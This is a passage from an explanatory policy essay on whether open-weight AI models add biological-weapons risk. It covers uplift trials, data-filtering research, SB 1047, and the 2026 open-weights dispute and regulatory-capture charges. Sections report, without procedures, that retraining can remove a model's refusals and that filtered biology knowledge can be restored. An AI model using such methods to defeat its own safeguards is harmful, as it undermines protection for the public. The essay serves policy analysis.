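| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |

Beam also came eleventh on two further tests, in which models used software tools to carry out multi-step design tasks. The ranks support the company's claim that Beam is within the range of existing models. But this offers little reassurance, because the last column shows that Beam scored well above the expert reference on all four knowledge tests, and all the other models did too on the questions about human pathogens. The release decision used a moving baseline. A "Limited" rating means that a model is similar to what people can already download, and a model could receive it even if all of those models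 were dangerous.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group had a higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores suggest that the plans were poor, but the trial could not measure uplift because it had no internet-only group for comparison. 1a3orn made the same criticism of the 2023 hackathon.

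The company's biology tests measured Beam with its refusals in place, so they did not repeat OpenAI's worst-case exercise. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, more than all but one of the other models. That is useful protection against a casual user, but not against someone prepared to retrain the model.

### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

If training can remove refusals, a developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training language models from scratch on the rest. The models stayed largely ignorant even when the researchers retrained them on such text, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added later. The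 filtering did not harm their other abilities. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

This result is encouraging for open-weight developers, and it came partly from an organisation that opposes restrictions. However, the models were small, and filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the model's biology scores.

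Filtering looks weaker for biological design tools. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, the successor to the Evo model that Johns Hopkins had cited. Evo 2's developers had left out the same group of viruses. A small amount of retraining restored the model's performance on viruses closely related to those in the new data, but restoring it for more distant relatives was much harder. Retraining also improved its predictions of how mutations affect viruses, raising the correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match. The new figure is close to that of a comparable model trained without filtering, but still weak. The experiment shows that the filter was easy to undo, but it does not show that the retrained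 model could design a dangerous virus.

The two results are compatible. A language model has to learn laboratory procedures from text, so it has little to learn from if nearly all the relevant text is missing. A DNA model learns general patterns from millions of harmless sequences, and many of these patterns probably apply to viruses too. Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering is inadequate as the only safeguard for such models.

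### Which objections the results support

The evidence counts most against the argument that dangerous information is already public. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who could search the whole web but had no AI did far worse than people with AI. Public information can still be hard for a novice to find, understand and apply.

The objection about laboratory work has the best support, because the only large hands-on trial found no significant benefit from using AI models. But that result was partly due to bad advice from the models, and newer models give bad advice less often.

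Some evidence also supports the claim that closed models are no safer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. However, they were answering test questions rather than openly planning an attack, and few used Opus 4, the model with Anthropic's stricter protections. None of these experiments tests whether openness helps defenders or whether regulation entrenches large companies.

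None of these studies compares a retrained open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, and the internet alone in a single trial, which would be the most direct test of marginal risk. The gpt-oss and Beam assessments suggest that each release added little beyond the open models already available. That is a reason not to single out either release, but the assessments don't show how much risk open models have added in total.

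A null result applies only to the models, users and tasks tested. The Active Site trial tested closed models from the summer of 2025. Open models are now only months behind the closed frontier, so anyone can download one that is more capable, at least in general ability, than those in the trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials covers only releases that a developer can still correct if a later trial finds a problem, which excludes open-weight models.

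## The charge that biorisk claims protect closed developers

Some of the companies that warn about open weights also sell access to closed models, and a rule restricting strong open models would spare them cheap competition. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve established companies by keeping competitors out. Uplift trials can't settle the objection, because a rule could reduce biorisk and still protect the market position of the companies that asked for it.

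### How capture would work

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for the firm. He borrowed economists' terms for two kinds of people who support a reform. During American Prohibition, "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers tend to win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that those banks had since become much larger.

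In AI, the argument starts with fixed costs. Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen saying on a podcast that big companies want a barrier that forces everyone in the business to have "fleets of lawyers". Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification of advanced models.

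Open developers also cannot promise to control what later users do. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) call rules that demand such control "bans in disguise". For example, a law might require developers to revoke the licences of certain users, which open-source licences don't allow. The paper also quotes Ben Brooks, then at the model developer Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison works for tracing but not for biorisk, because a model might help someone solve a laboratory problem and paper can't.

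The last step in the argument is that a licensing body would need staff who can judge the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the companies it would regulate. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. A regulator that depended on such companies might adopt their idea of what is safe.

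Lawmakers can deal with the first problem by exempting small developers and the last by paying for independent expertise. The problem of control is harder to solve because it comes from publishing the weights.

### Few of the accusations are about biology

LeCun's best-known accusation was about AI risk in general. According to Futurism, he wrote in October 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. The Decoder reported that shortly before he left Meta, he accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people, but he was talking about a cyberattack.

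David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made a similarly general charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

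Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. The debate over open weights usually measures marginal risk against closed models instead. Casado's examples of false alarms were an early OpenAI text generator and election deepfakes, neither of which has much bearing on pathogens.

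Andreessen addressed biology briefly. He agreed that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but answered that making a biological weapon is already a crime and that governments should use AI for biological defence. But the threat of prosecution may not deter someone who is prepared to die in an attack, and defences help only if they are ready in time. Ramaswamy and Perault recount Amodei telling the US Senate that bad actors could repurpose open models for biological attacks. They respond by citing the NTIA report, whose findings on uplift were about the models of mid-2024.

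### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is a good test of the capture argument because it reached the governor with its requirements fully written out. It applied to models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill's list of critical harms began with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties.

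The bill let developers release a model without the state's prior approval. They had up to 30 days after release to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. However, the bill required testing and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had to enforce these rules in court, where the attorney general could seek an order against a violator. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations.

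The legislature had partly accepted the objection that dangerous information is already public by not counting harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exemption might have been too generous, since novices in the trials often failed to use what they could find on the web.

The bill's rules on modified models were more awkward for open developers. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill required a "kill switch", but this applied only to models under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on a sufficiently large fine-tuning run became the developer of a new model. For cheaper changes, the original developer still had to test what users might turn the model into and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Removing a model's refusals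 costs far less than $10 million. If a model was dangerous without them, its developer could hardly have claimed to take reasonable care while publishing the weights. The bill would probably have effectively banned the open release of such models, but not of models that stayed harmless after fine-tuning.

Andreessen Horowitz and Meta opposed it, and Meta argued that it would discourage open-source development. Ramaswamy and Perault object to the duties to protect models against misuse and modification and to make a model's actions traceable to that model. They don't mention that the first duty covered modified versions only if the developer controlled them, or that the second applied only "to the extent reasonably possible".

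The bill offers little support for the claim about fixed costs, since few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. Start-ups could still have lost out if Meta had stopped giving them free models to build on. The bill also tried to limit the influence of established companies. It would have created a nine-member board to approve updates to the rules, with a seat for the open-source community and another for a weapons expert, and barred members from having a financial interest in any company it regulated. Closed developers were divided over the bill, with OpenAI opposing it and Anthropic cautiously supporting the amended version.

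### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention open models or regulatory capture.

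In biology, Newsom's first complaint is an argument for more regulation, because many biological design tools are small and would have fallen below the bill's threshold. Biden's 2023 order had set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Newsom's second complaint is closer to Andreessen Horowitz's view that governments should regulate harmful uses rather than development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered in his newsletter, thezvi, that nobody could enforce limits on use once a dangerous system existed. This is especially true of open-weight models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

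### From the AI Action Plan to Kimi K3

Federal policy moved in favour of open weights. Ramaswamy and Perault recount that, near the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department left open weights out of a new export rule because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated promoting open weights as compatible with testing for biorisk. It had a section on encouraging open models, and it also called for government evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, including biological weapons, and for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders.

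A year later, officials were considering restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the change to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions because, he said, Chinese companies were stealing from American ones through distillation. He also wanted Chinese models to meet American standards, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

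The public case for restrictions was therefore mainly about trade and competition with China. This partly supports the capture argument, because a ban on that basis would have protected American companies whether or not the models were dangerous. But it does not show that warnings about biorisk caused the threat of a ban.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its first 25 signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

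The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams can find and repair flaws. They never mention biology, where defenders can't make repairs nearly as quickly.

They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". In biology, this could mean waiting for a convincing laboratory trial or for an epidemic, and the letter does not specify which.

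The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but takes no position on mandatory testing, so companies with different views could easily sign it. OpenAI's signature, for example, doesn't show that the company considers the biological danger small. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* relays a claim that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing.

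### Amodei's reply and Anthropic's terms

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. He also admitted that the ban he opposed would protect American AI companies from competition. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily help defenders, saying he feared that biology favours attackers.

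His first concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States, a danger he said did not depend on whether the weights were open. His second was biological and cyber misuse. Two of his three proposals, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, mainly address the first concern. Only the third, mandatory testing, is aimed directly at biorisk.

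In its June framework, Anthropic offered governments several options for how testing might lead to a block, without choosing one.

| | SB 1047 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those training models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
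| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Regular review by an independent evaluator |
| Permission needed before release | No | No |
| How the state could intervene | Attorney general sues | Options include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already released |
| Limits on that power | Courts decide | Options include making the agency go to court and confining it to listed violations |

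Under the framework, an agency could stop a company from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation, though this is not pre-approval in the strict sense. A company could be in violation if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model "as deployed", even with its safeguards in place. A closed model with working filters might pass this test while an equally capable open model failed. The framework also says that regulators should hold equally capable models to the same standards, but it does not explain how to reconcile this with the "as deployed" test. Limits on models already released would also not affect downloaded copies.

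Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, replied that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It objected mainly to a crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. That would be right if every developer had to take the tests, but an American law requiring them would not bind Chinese developers, and the crackdown might slow those developers down.

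Techdirt also warned that mandatory testing could become a formality that only the largest companies could afford. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt most small developers, but Anthropic's own costs might be low because it already publishes safety plans and test results much like those it wants to require. A large open developer without a system for producing them would have to build one. Techdirt dismissed the warning about pandemic viruses as "a bit of fear-mongering" without examining the biological evidence.

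### Who gains from openness

The companies defending open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when many organisations run their own models instead of renting access from a few laboratories. The chip controls that Amodei wants would also cost it sales in China. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz gain if their start-ups can build on free models. Cloud companies can charge for running open models. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes, but this revenue may help explain why it signed the letter.

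Meta's position has changed with its business. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta could afford to publish its models because it did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta has since kept its Muse Spark model closed. In July 2026, the same month Meta signed the letter, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But a company can make a closed model widely available, so his statement is not a promise to publish weights.

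Closed developers don't always benefit from warnings about danger. The Decoder suggests that Amodei's warnings about Anthropic's models helped prompt the June 2026 order that led the company to switch two of them off. The Next Web reported that Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor, launched an open-weight model the next day and cited the shutdown as proof that American models were unreliable, and that its shares rose 33%. Anthropic and OpenAI also want different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them.

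### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Whether a model helps a novice grow a virus depends on the model, the novice and the laboratory, not on whether closed developers profit from fear of biological weapons. Andreessen himself wrote that identifying people's motives was not enough, and that their arguments deserved consideration on the merits.

A motive is still a good reason to check the evidence, especially if the company that benefits from a result also produced it. Anthropic ran the trial it cited when it tightened its model's safeguards, and Reflection AI rated its own open model's biological risk as "Limited". Both results need outside replication. But some people who take the danger seriously, including the biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins, have no model to sell, so commercial interest can't explain the whole concern.

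The charge of regulatory capture is about a rule's effects, so it can be true even if everyone who supports the rule is sincere. It is therefore most useful as a guide to designing rules. A rule is less likely to entrench large companies if it exempts small developers, uses evaluators whom those companies don't pay directly, and lets developers challenge a decision to block a model in court. Anthropic's framework includes versions of all three, though it presents the last two as options. None of them helps a large open developer whose model becomes dangerous after cheap fine-tuning. In that case the rule would favour closed models because of a real difference in risk.

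### What Washington had done by December 2026

By mid-October, the US government had not imposed the threatened ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had not put their developers on its trade blacklist either. Zhou described narrower measures, including limits on government purchases and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic against distillation.

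In November, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to remote use through data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule restricts access to computing power but not the publication of weights. Of Amodei's three proposals, the government had acted most clearly on chips. Companies had begun to act on distillation themselves. Federal testing before release, the proposal aimed most directly at biorisk, was still voluntary.
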